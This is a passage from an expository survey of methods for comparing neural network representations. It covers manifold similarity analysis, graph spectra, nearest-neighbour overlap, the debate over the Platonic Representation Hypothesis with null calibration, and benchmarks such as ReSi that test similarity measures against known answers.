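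Narrow Gaussian CKA gave a score of 0.8 when comparing a flat sheet with a copy doubled in both directions. It gave the same score when comparing the sheet with a copy doubled in one direction and halved in the other. The spectral ratio distance is 0 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second.

MSA averages d_SR over the inputs. In the three-unit example, the distance at (x, y) is 1 − 1/√(1 + x² + y²), which is zero at the origin and grows as (x, y) moves away from it. The average is 0.17 over a disc of radius 1 and 0.50 over a disc of radius 2.83, so an MSA score is meaningful only if the range of inputs is stated.

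Vision scientists had already compared models through the same eigenvalues, one image at a time. If every unit has independent Gaussian noise of equal strength, G is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily an ideal observer can detect a small change to the image. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) looks for the two distortions whose relative visibility differs most across models. For two models, the largest difference on a logarithmic scale is log √(λ_max/λ_min), so it always ranks pairs of models in the same order as d_SR.

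Finding the distortions also lets researchers test the comparison on people. Feather and colleagues took four models of early vision that earlier work had fitted to human ratings of distorted images. For each model, they scaled two distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both. For two of the four models, one of the scaled distortions was obvious to the eye and the other was invisible, a clear mismatch with human vision. This was an informal inspection, not an experiment, but it shows that an average such as MSA leaves out the directions in which the models differ.

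### Two ways to learn the same classes

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino first tried MSA on networks that learn in different ways. Each network had one hidden layer of 500 units and learned to sort points in a square into wedge-shaped classes. Some networks started from small random weights, which lets training reshape the hidden layer (rich learning). Others started from weights a hundred times larger, and their hidden layers changed little from their random start (lazy learning).

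The units' activation function, tanh, is nearly a straight line for small inputs and flat for large ones. The rich networks therefore began with an almost undistorted copy of the square. Training drew points together near the centre of each class and stretched the regions near class boundaries. In the lazy networks, many units began at their limits of −1 or 1, which produced an irregular geometry that training barely changed.

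Rich and lazy networks were nearly identical under Procrustes. Under MSA, they were less similar to each other than networks of the same type trained from different random seeds, and most of the difference came from inputs near the class boundaries.

The researchers then compared networks that differed in learning regime, number of classes or random seed. MSA similarity fell in fairly even steps as more of these differed. Procrustes, RSA and Gaussian CKA ranked the pairs in the same order as MSA, with a rank correlation of 1, so these extrinsic measures also detected the differences, but their scores covered a narrower range. A near-perfect Procrustes score is misleading here without the scores of similar networks as a baseline.

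### Remembering two angles

In the next memory task, a network received two angles one after the other, waited for a variable delay, and then reproduced them in order. Pairs of angles form a torus, so the input manifold is known exactly. The researchers trained recurrent networks and state-space models, which here consisted of two linear dynamical systems with a nonlinear function between them.

MSA can compare a network with itself at different times. The recurrent network's torus kept a similar geometry throughout the delay, but the state-space model's did not. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest that the state-space model's geometry changed because linear dynamics cannot hold a ring or torus of stable states. A linear system may instead store the angles in rotating activity, which shears the torus.

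To compare the two kinds of model, they added time as a third input coordinate, which makes G a 3 × 3 matrix. They also used RSA and dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). DSA fits a linear rule that predicts each network's next state, then compares the rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

| Measure | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Geometry | Separated the trained architectures, but rated a trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models |
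| DSA | Dynamics | More sensitive to architecture, but rated untrained recurrent networks as most similar to trained state-space models |
| MSA | Geometry and dynamics | Similarity reflected both architecture and training |

MSA's ordering is the most plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of intrinsic geometry, because MSA had information about both shape and time and each of the other measures had only one. MSA's ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other rankings, which had a correlation of only 0.4 with each other. One would expect this pattern if MSA combined shape and time.

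The researchers also applied MSA to Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. They replaced G with the Fisher information matrix of the model's output distribution and used a two-dimensional grid of blends between four prompts as the input manifold. The geometry changed steadily as they increased guidance, the setting that controls how closely images follow the prompt. This shows that the method works on a large model, but they had no independent answer to check the results against.

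### What MSA misses on the rings

The rings have one input, the date, so J is a single column and G is a single number, which is 1 for the plain ring, 17 for the folded ring and 4 for the merged ring. Two numbers have only one generalised eigenvalue, which is both the largest and the smallest, so the spectral ratio distance is 1 − √1 = 0 for every pair.

This happens with any two curves, however unevenly their points are spaced. MSA could not distinguish an evenly spaced curve from GPT-2's curve of years, where recent years are much further apart than early ones. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge that MSA is uninformative in one dimension.

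This happens because d_SR ignores stretching that is equal in all directions, even if the amount varies from place to place. On a surface, for example, MSA gives a globe and its Mercator map a distance of zero because the map preserves angles, even though it doubles lengths at 60° north relative to the equator. MSA would likewise fail to detect that a network represents some inputs far more finely than others, if the extra detail is the same in every direction.

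Other distances between matrices keep the missing information. *Differential geometry with extreme eigenvalues in the positive semidefinite cone* (2023) describes two of them as members of one family:

affine-invariant distance = √[(log λ₁)² + (log λ₂)² + …]

Thompson distance = the largest |log λᵢ|.

With one eigenvalue, both distances equal |log λ|, which is zero only if the two numbers match. The Hilbert distance, log(λ_max/λ_min), does not help because with a single eigenvalue it is always log 1 = 0. *Geometric statistics with subspace structure preservation for SPD matrices* (2024) gives its formula next to Thompson's. The spectral ratio distance is the Hilbert distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is also always zero here.

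The affine-invariant distance also responds to overall size, which is a drawback of switching to it. It puts the plain and folded rings 2.83 apart, although they differ only in size and bending. A researcher can bring that distance to zero by first rescaling the curves to the same total length. The distance still reflects uneven spacing after rescaling. If a ring passes through half the year twice as fast as the other half, its average distance from the plain ring is 0.69.

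To test MSA itself, we can turn each ring into a tube by adding a second input, h, and one more unit that outputs h. The metric is then a 2 × 2 matrix. The last column of the table shows the same tubes after rescaling the ring coordinates so that one day's step has the same length on all three.

| Pair | Rings, affine-invariant | Rings, MSA | Tubes, MSA | Rescaled tubes, MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
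| Plain and folded | 2.83 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Plain and merged | 1.39 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Folded and merged | 1.45 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

Before rescaling, the scores reflect only how much each tube stretches the date relative to h. After rescaling, MSA correctly gives the plain and folded tubes a distance of zero, because they differ only by bending. But it also gives zero for the merged tube, which places January on top of July.

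No choice of matrix distance fixes this, because G describes only what happens to an input's immediate neighbours, and January's neighbours are equally far away on all three rescaled tubes. The absolute-value unit from the first section has the same problem. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so G is 1, the same as for a unit that outputs x, even though the absolute-value unit gives 3 and −3 the same output. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give another example, though they don't dwell on this consequence. They wrap a sheet several times around a cylinder so that it passes through itself, and the MSA distance from the flat sheet is exactly zero.

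According to *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), the pullback metric contains all the information about a representation's intrinsic geometry. This is true only if the network maps different inputs to different positions. MSA detects when neighbouring inputs merge. If a network stops responding to one variable, λ_min falls to zero and the MSA distance from a network that still responds to it reaches its maximum of 1. Detecting when distant inputs merge requires a separate check, such as looking for pairs of inputs whose representations have a cross-validated Euclidean distance near zero.

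### What the method needs

MSA needs the network's function, not just its activations, because J depends on how activations change between inputs. For an artificial network, software can compute J automatically. For a brain, researchers first have to fit a model to the recordings, which usually takes dense sampling, whereas RSA and CKA can work with a few dozen separate stimuli.

The fitted model must also have the right slopes. An error of 0.01 sin(100x) never moves an activation by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 1. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that the error in MSA is at most proportional to the error in the Jacobians, and that the bound is weaker where a network compresses some directions much more than others. They also construct a rippled sheet. As its ripples get smaller and closer together, its Procrustes distance from a flat sheet approaches 0 while its MSA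 distance approaches 1. Overfitting to measurement noise could have a similar effect.

MSA requires a known input manifold with few dimensions, which is realistic for inputs that vary by two angles but not for all natural images. To apply it to the image classifier ResNet-18, the researchers used a second network to blend three ImageNet photographs into a continuous triangle of images. The geometry changed gradually from layer to layer, but they tested only that triangle. Words present a further difficulty because they don't vary continuously, and no token lies between Monday and Tuesday.

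### Relative geodesic representations

*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal et al., 2025) uses a pullback metric to match points rather than to score whole networks. Its metric measures how a step in the hidden layer changes the network's output, whereas MSA measures how a step in the input changes the hidden layer. The distance between two activation vectors is the length of a path between them, measured in the output space. The method describes each input by its distances to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, and matches inputs across networks by comparing these distances.

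Finding the shortest path would be slow, so Yu and colleagues take the straight line between the two activation vectors, cut it into short steps and add up the changes in output. The result can't be shorter than the true geodesic. They also compared the energy of the straight and geodesic paths, a quantity closely related to length, and found a rank correlation of at least 0.99 on 100 images. They warn that the approximation may fail far from the training data. A straight line from January to July on the folded ring immediately leaves the ring, so its length would depend on the network's outputs for activations it has never produced.

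The method matched images almost perfectly between autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) trained from different random starts. This is less surprising than it seems, because with only one step, the distance would be the difference between two reconstructed images, which any two good autoencoders share regardless of their hidden layers.

Vision models trained for other purposes have no such shared output, so Yu and colleagues added one by training a small network on top of each. One version of this network classified images, and the other identified individual training images. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the correct match, averaged over pairs of models, where 1 means the correct match always ranked first.

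| Images | Cosine to anchors | Path length, class output | Path length, individual-image output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The class version did worse than cosine on three of the five datasets. It does poorly when there are few classes, presumably because the output discards most differences between images of the same class. When the task was to classify one model's images with a classifier trained on another model, the class version beat cosine on every dataset except ImageNet, where it scored 0.50 and cosine scored 0.55.

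These results show that the choice of output matters greatly. They are weaker evidence for path length, because the added networks learned from the same data for every model, and the cosine comparison did not benefit from that training.

### Comparing graph spectra

Another intrinsic approach needs only activations. It links each point to its nearest neighbours to form a graph, then finds the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the points, and its eigenvalue measures how quickly the pattern varies over the graph. On a densely sampled ring, the patterns are waves such as cos t, sin t and cos 2t. The eigenvalues, listed from smallest to largest, are the graph's spectrum.

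*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compared the image model DINOv2 with the text model MiniLM on 1,000 photographs and their captions. After rescaling, the two spectra differed by only 0.043, where 0 means identical. Sarkar then fitted a functional map, a matrix that translates patterns on one graph into patterns on the other, using some known photograph-caption pairs as anchors. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) had already used this technique to align neural networks.

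If the two graphs had the same shape and matching points, each pattern would translate mainly into its counterpart. On average, less than 5% of the weight fell on the counterpart, compared with over 70% for typical pairs of matching 3D shapes. The map was also poor at finding the right caption for a photograph:

| Anchors | Functional map | Cosine to anchors | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
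| 100 | 2.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 26.6% | 55.5% |

Two representations can have similar spectra and still give poor retrieval, because a spectrum does not show where each input is. Shuffling the months around the plain ring would leave its spectrum unchanged but break almost every match. Sarkar concludes that the two models capture a similar amount of structure at each scale but organise it differently.

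Even the similarity of the spectra is uncertain evidence. Both graphs linked each of 1,000 points to 15 neighbours, and Sarkar acknowledges that this shared construction may account for some of the match. Computing spectra for random point clouds in the same way would show how much of the match it explains.

The test covered all 1,000 pairs, apparently including the anchors used for fitting, which made up 2%, 10% or 50% of the total. Procrustes scored only slightly above those percentages, so it may have recovered few pairs beyond the anchors. The functional map's scores did not exceed those percentages.

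In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a Procrustes rotation between two models' directions on some words and tested it on others, which makes their evidence for an extrinsic match stronger. Between language models, the rotated directions were 92% as effective at steering the output as those from an unrestricted linear map.

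A rotation also mapped directions from language models to image classifiers trained without any text. Adding the rotated direction for a new word raised the score of the matching class above almost all others. These directions describe how a layer affects the output, so the match does not show that the activations themselves have the same shape.

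## Neighbour overlap and the dispute over whether models converge

Two networks can place different distances between inputs and still agree on which inputs are alike. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap measures only this agreement. For each input, we list the k nearest other inputs in each network and find the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average share,

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k,

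where n is the number of inputs and N(i) and N′(i) are the two lists for input i. It is 1 if all the lists match. For unrelated networks it averages k/(n − 1), because each input on one list has that chance of being on the other.

### What the lists keep

The table gives the overlap for the rings of months, with ties broken at random.

| Inputs | Folded and plain | Folded and merged | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
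| 360 dates, k = 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 12 months, k = 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 12 months, k = 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 12 months, k = 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With 360 dates, each date's ten nearest neighbours on both the plain and folded rings are the five dates on each side of it. On the merged ring, each date shares its position with the date half a year away. Its ten nearest neighbours there are that date, the eight dates one or two steps from either of the pair, and one of the four dates three steps away. On average, 4.5 of these ten are also among its ten nearest neighbours on the plain ring.

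With only twelve months, the fold puts wrong entries in the neighbour lists. July is January's nearest neighbour on the folded ring. For k = 5, the folded ring's lists are identical to the merged ring's, and the folded ring's overlap with the plain ring is below chance. Neighbour overlap needs dense sampling for the same reason a neighbour graph does.

Neighbour lists omit all distances. If one network spaces the years 1900 to 1999 evenly along a line and another spaces them on the logarithmic scale that fitted GPT-2's years, their overlap at k = 10 is still 0.99. The lists also omit how distant groups are arranged. If two networks form tight clusters of cats, dogs and cars, their overlap can be 1 even if one puts the cats beside the dogs and the other puts the cats beside the cars.

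### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Neighbour overlap became prominent through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that artificial networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

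Their mathematical argument imagines a world of discrete events, in which every image and every sentence is a one-to-one record of an event. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under suitable conditions, the inner product of the vectors for observations a and b becomes

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Replacing every image with its matching sentence leaves these probabilities unchanged, so an image network and a text network end up with the same kernel. Real captions omit much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover this case.

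"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using k = 10 nearest neighbours. Models that performed well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to one another. The paper then compared vision models given 1,024 images from Wikipedia with language models given the images' captions. For each pair of models, it computed the overlap between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest value. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision models.

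The highest score was 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 was noise or a major difference between the models.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity a model assigns to two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But their proof covers the whole kernel, including such pairs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, whereas neighbour overlap is a much weaker test.

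An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs may not be close to it. If points fill a 20-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube containing 1% of them has sides 79% as long. On a manifold with that many dimensions, an input's nearest neighbours could easily lie on the other side of a fold.

### How width and depth raise the scores

Larger models can also score higher without being more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) attribute this to width and depth.

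Murphy and colleagues found that random activity in wide layers gives a high CKA. This chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n while that ratio is small, where d is the layer's width (its number of units) and n is the number of inputs. In the comparisons of vision and language models, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, where k is the number of nearest neighbours the researcher chooses to compare for each input.

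Shi and colleagues give the exact average of linear CKA after shuffling which inputs correspond:

√(R R′) / (n − 1),

where R and R′ are the two participation ratios. The plain ring has a ratio of 2 and the folded ring 2.94. With twelve months, their average CKA after shuffling is 0.22, so their actual score of 0.24 is barely above chance. With 360 dates the actual score is still 0.24, but the chance level is only 0.007.

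Width also inflates CKA when two representations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two noisy representations that share part of their signal. If the number of inputs stays fixed as the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 even though its true value stays below 1.

The second cause, depth, matters because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model give 768 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above their average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

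### Null calibration, step by step

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by finding out how high the reported score would be if the inputs did not correspond:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which image, using the same shuffle for every layer of a model.
3. Recompute all the layer pairs and keep the highest score again.
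4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Sort these results together with T, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold, c.
6. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score that shuffled data often reach becomes 0. Taking the maximum again in step 3 is essential, because calibrating each layer pair separately and then choosing the best would again inflate scores for models with more layers.

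Calibration can reverse a trend. If a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17.

In tests on random data, calibrated scores stayed at zero for all widths and depths. The researchers then repeated the comparison of Wikipedia images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ranking by ability.

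| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The global measures lost much of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept almost all of it. The same contrast appeared between video models and language models, though neighbour overlap rose clearly only with the larger video models.

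All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both kinds of measure, so the images and captions share some global structure. The dispute is about whether more capable models share more of it.

Gröger and colleagues propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because if all distances between inputs are the same in two models, each input must also have the same neighbours in both.

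They add that inputs have the same neighbours across models, but not the same distances to those neighbours. Their evidence is that Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1 fell to about zero after calibration. This is weak evidence, because a kernel this narrow needs far denser data than 1,024 varied inputs provide. Even two unit-length vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a kernel similarity of only 0.00005 at that bandwidth.

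### Separating scale from distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. The difference in their trends could come from either change, so the paper tests all four combinations.

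They needed a global measure that ignores distances, and based it on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Building the tree means going through all pairs of inputs from the closest to the furthest and linking each pair unless a chain of links already connects them. The tree for n inputs has n − 1 links. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of these links that two networks have in common. Unrelated trees share about two links on average, so the overlap expected by chance is about 2/n.

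On the folded ring with 360 dates, every link in the tree joins adjacent dates, as on the plain ring. When the folded ring has only twelve months, the first six links join opposite months, so at most 5 of the 11 links can match those on the plain ring.

To add distances, You and colleagues keep the same shared links but count each one as

w = exp(−|log(d/d′)| / τ)

instead of 1. Here d and d′ are the link's lengths in the two networks, after dividing by the 90th percentile of each network's distances. The tolerance τ sets how closely the lengths must agree. A link whose lengths differ by 10% counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, as 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and as almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

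They applied this to the same 204 pairs of models, with null calibration. The first two result columns in the table show how much of the original score remained. The last two show the average rank correlation between the score and language model size within each model family.

| Requirement | Neighbours: score | Tree: score | Neighbours: trend | Tree: trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same links | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
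| τ = 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The trend is strong in both combinations without distances (top row) and weaker at both scales when distances are added (rows below). You and colleagues conclude that the important contrast is between links and distances, not between local and global structure. The trend with vision model size also weakened, and 143 pairs of video and language models showed a similar pattern.

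A stricter tolerance must lower every score, so the falling scores are less informative than the falling trends. But the scores still give a rough estimate of how much the two networks disagree. If |log(d/d′)| followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.16, the neighbour scores would be 86%, 38% and 5.9% at the first three tolerances, very close to the actual scores. The two networks' distances between shared neighbours therefore differ by roughly 17%, which might count as good agreement for some purposes.

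Even the trend is weak evidence at the strictest tolerance. With 1,024 inputs, k = 10 and an overlap of 0.1, the networks share about 1,000 neighbour relations. Only 0.08% of that score remains at this tolerance, equivalent to less than one shared relation, so the result depends on a few near-exact coincidences. The fall from 0.91 to 0.38 between the top row and τ = 0.1 is much better evidence because many shared relations still contribute.

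### Could folds explain the disagreement about distance?

The rings show how a fold could lower these scores. With 360 dates, the plain and folded rings have identical neighbours, and all steps on the folded ring are longer by almost the same factor. But the fold limits the straight-line distance between distant dates, and the 90th percentile depends on those distances. After division by that percentile, a short step on the folded ring is still 1.9 times as long as on the plain ring. The neighbour score falls from 1 to 0.52 at τ = 1 and to 0.001 at τ = 0.1, although the two rings have the same intrinsic geometry apart from scale. Using geodesic distances would bring the score back to 1.

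You et al. ran a similar check on the real models. They kept the shared links but replaced their straight-line lengths with lengths that adapt to the local shape of the data. Around each input, they found the ten directions in which its 30 nearest neighbours vary most, and divided differences in each direction by the spread in that direction. For links in the spanning tree, they added up these lengths along the shortest path through a neighbour graph.

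Agreement did not improve. At τ = 0.1, the neighbour score kept 26% of its original value, compared with 39% for straight lines, and the tree score kept 20%, compared with 35%. The trend with model size again weakened as the tolerance became stricter, so folds in an otherwise shared geometry are not an obvious explanation. But estimating ten directions from 30 neighbours adds error, and a graph of 1,024 varied inputs could contain many short circuits. The check does not support a shared intrinsic geometry, but it is too rough to rule one out.

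### How global is a spanning tree?

A spanning tree connects all the inputs, but most of its links are local. The construction takes the closest pairs first, so the first pair that includes a given input joins it to its nearest neighbour. The input has no links yet, so the tree must include this one. Each link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the tree's links are of this kind.

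Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two models' spanning trees had in common. Spanning-tree overlap and neighbour overlap therefore largely measure the same thing, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between them across their model pairs.

The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, are a better test of global structure. In over 90% of pairs, the models shared more of these links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of shared links rises with model size. The top row of the table is therefore weaker evidence for global convergence than it appears.

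They also tested one possible reason models might share neighbours but not distances. One network could stretch or compress the other's distances while keeping them in the same order, which would lower CKA but leave every neighbour list unchanged. They predicted each vision model's squared distances from a language model's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never falls. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. Most of the remaining mismatch is therefore in which pairs of inputs are further apart, and rescaling all the distances by the same rule would not remove it.

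### Calibration can create a trend or remove one

The case against global convergence also has a weakness. Calibration compares the best layer pair's score with a threshold that, according to Shi and colleagues, follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may be a different pair. If larger models have some layers with many more effective dimensions, the threshold can rise faster than the best score, even if the best-matching layers have become more similar.

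They tested this in four families of language models. Calibration changed the trend in linear CKA from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In Pythia, where the score rose faster than the threshold, the trend changed little, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in CKA in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Two of the families had only three sizes of model, too few for a reliable trend.

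Debiased CKA makes the disagreement harder to resolve. Its average chance level is already zero, so calibration should change it little. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved its trend by 0.06 or less in every family, but Gröger and colleagues found that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Some of the difference may arise because Gröger and colleagues calculated one correlation across all families, while Shi and colleagues reported averages within families.

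Neighbour overlap, too, depends on settings such as the number of inputs. With k fixed at 10, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. More images bring the ten nearest neighbours closer, so the overlap depends on finer distinctions. The chance level fell even faster, so the overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. When k was a fixed share of the images, the results for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without both k and the number of images.

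Another setting is how to treat unusually large activations. Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile before scaling the vectors to length one. The table shows the effect of this cutoff in BLOOMZ. The scores come from layers halfway through the models, with the average score after shuffling subtracted.

| Measure | Trend with large values cut off | Trend without the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
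| Linear CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.84 | −0.92 |

As the models get larger, they converge in one column and diverge in the other, even though both columns use the same models, images and captions. A claim that models converge must therefore specify the measure, the layers, the preprocessing and the number of inputs before anyone can check it.

Gröger and colleagues agree with You and colleagues that, when large activations are cut off, the best-matching layers of more capable vision and language models share more nearest neighbours on about 1,000 images and captions, even after calibration. Both also find weaker evidence that distances converge. They disagree about whether the shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods, and no trend has yet emerged for the links that could show this.

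## Tests of similarity measures in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows how similar two language models are, so researchers can't use the dispute over convergence to decide which measure to trust. But they can build networks knowing in advance which pairs should be more similar. Suppose they train two networks on correctly labelled images and two on randomly labelled ones. A good measure should rate the two networks trained on correct labels as more similar to each other than either is to a network trained on random labels. The measure only has to rank the pairs correctly, so its exact scores don't matter.

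*ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), uses two kinds of tests. Grounding by design assumes that training networks differently produces the intended differences in their representations. Grounding by prediction assumes that networks with different outputs should have different representations. Both assumptions can fail, because the training may not produce the intended differences, and different outputs may come from the final classifier rather than from the representation it takes as input.

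Even an ideal similarity measure would not match behaviour perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega found that networks with very similar representations nearly always performed similarly, but that networks with dissimilar representations often did too.

### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance and canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

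CCA finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Stretching or shearing a representation doesn't change the result. If we average over the smaller layer's units, CCA gives the folded ring a perfect score of 1 with both the plain ring and the merged ring, because the folded ring contains a copy of each. Ding and colleagues mainly used a version that gives more weight to sums that account for more of the activity.

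One test of specificity compared BERT language models trained from different random seeds. According to weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better and could distinguish the matching layer 7 from layers only three away. Procrustes needed a gap of four or five layers.

The sensitivity test gave the opposite result. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until each measure gave a larger distance from the original layer than between two random seeds. They also trained a linear readout to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and its accuracy was 80% before any deletion.

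| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Readout accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA did not detect that the readout had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The rings show how this can happen. Deleting the two smallest of the folded ring's four principal components leaves the merged ring, yet CKA between the two rings is still 0.97.

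Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into a benchmark. They took the most accurate representation in each set as a reference and checked whether representations further from it were less accurate. The table gives rank correlations for language models.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
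| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unfamiliar sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was always the best measure or close to it, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for new measures. Its overall lead was small, with an average of 0.58 on the language tests compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for CCA. No measure did well in the last two rows.

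*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* damages networks more directly, by switching off groups of units. It measures the effect on the network's own performance because a linear readout may use information that the network ignores. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues report that when researchers deleted units from image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA tracked the changes in function better than CCA did.

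### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of the tests use the predictions of networks trained from different seeds to check whether measured similarity falls as the networks differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs.

The other four rely on design:

- **Random labels:** networks train on labels that are random to different degrees.
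- **Shortcuts:** the training data contain a clue to the answer, such as a coloured dot whose colour matches the image's class, and the clue is more reliable for some networks than for others.
- **Augmentation:** networks train on data with different amounts of distortion, such as noise added to images.
- **Layers:** within one network, layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart.

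The table shows results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes. The accuracy, output and layer columns are rank correlations. The other three columns show how well each measure distinguished same-group pairs of networks from mixed pairs. A perfect measure scores 1. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so guessing would score about 0.29.

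| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Noise | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour overlap | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
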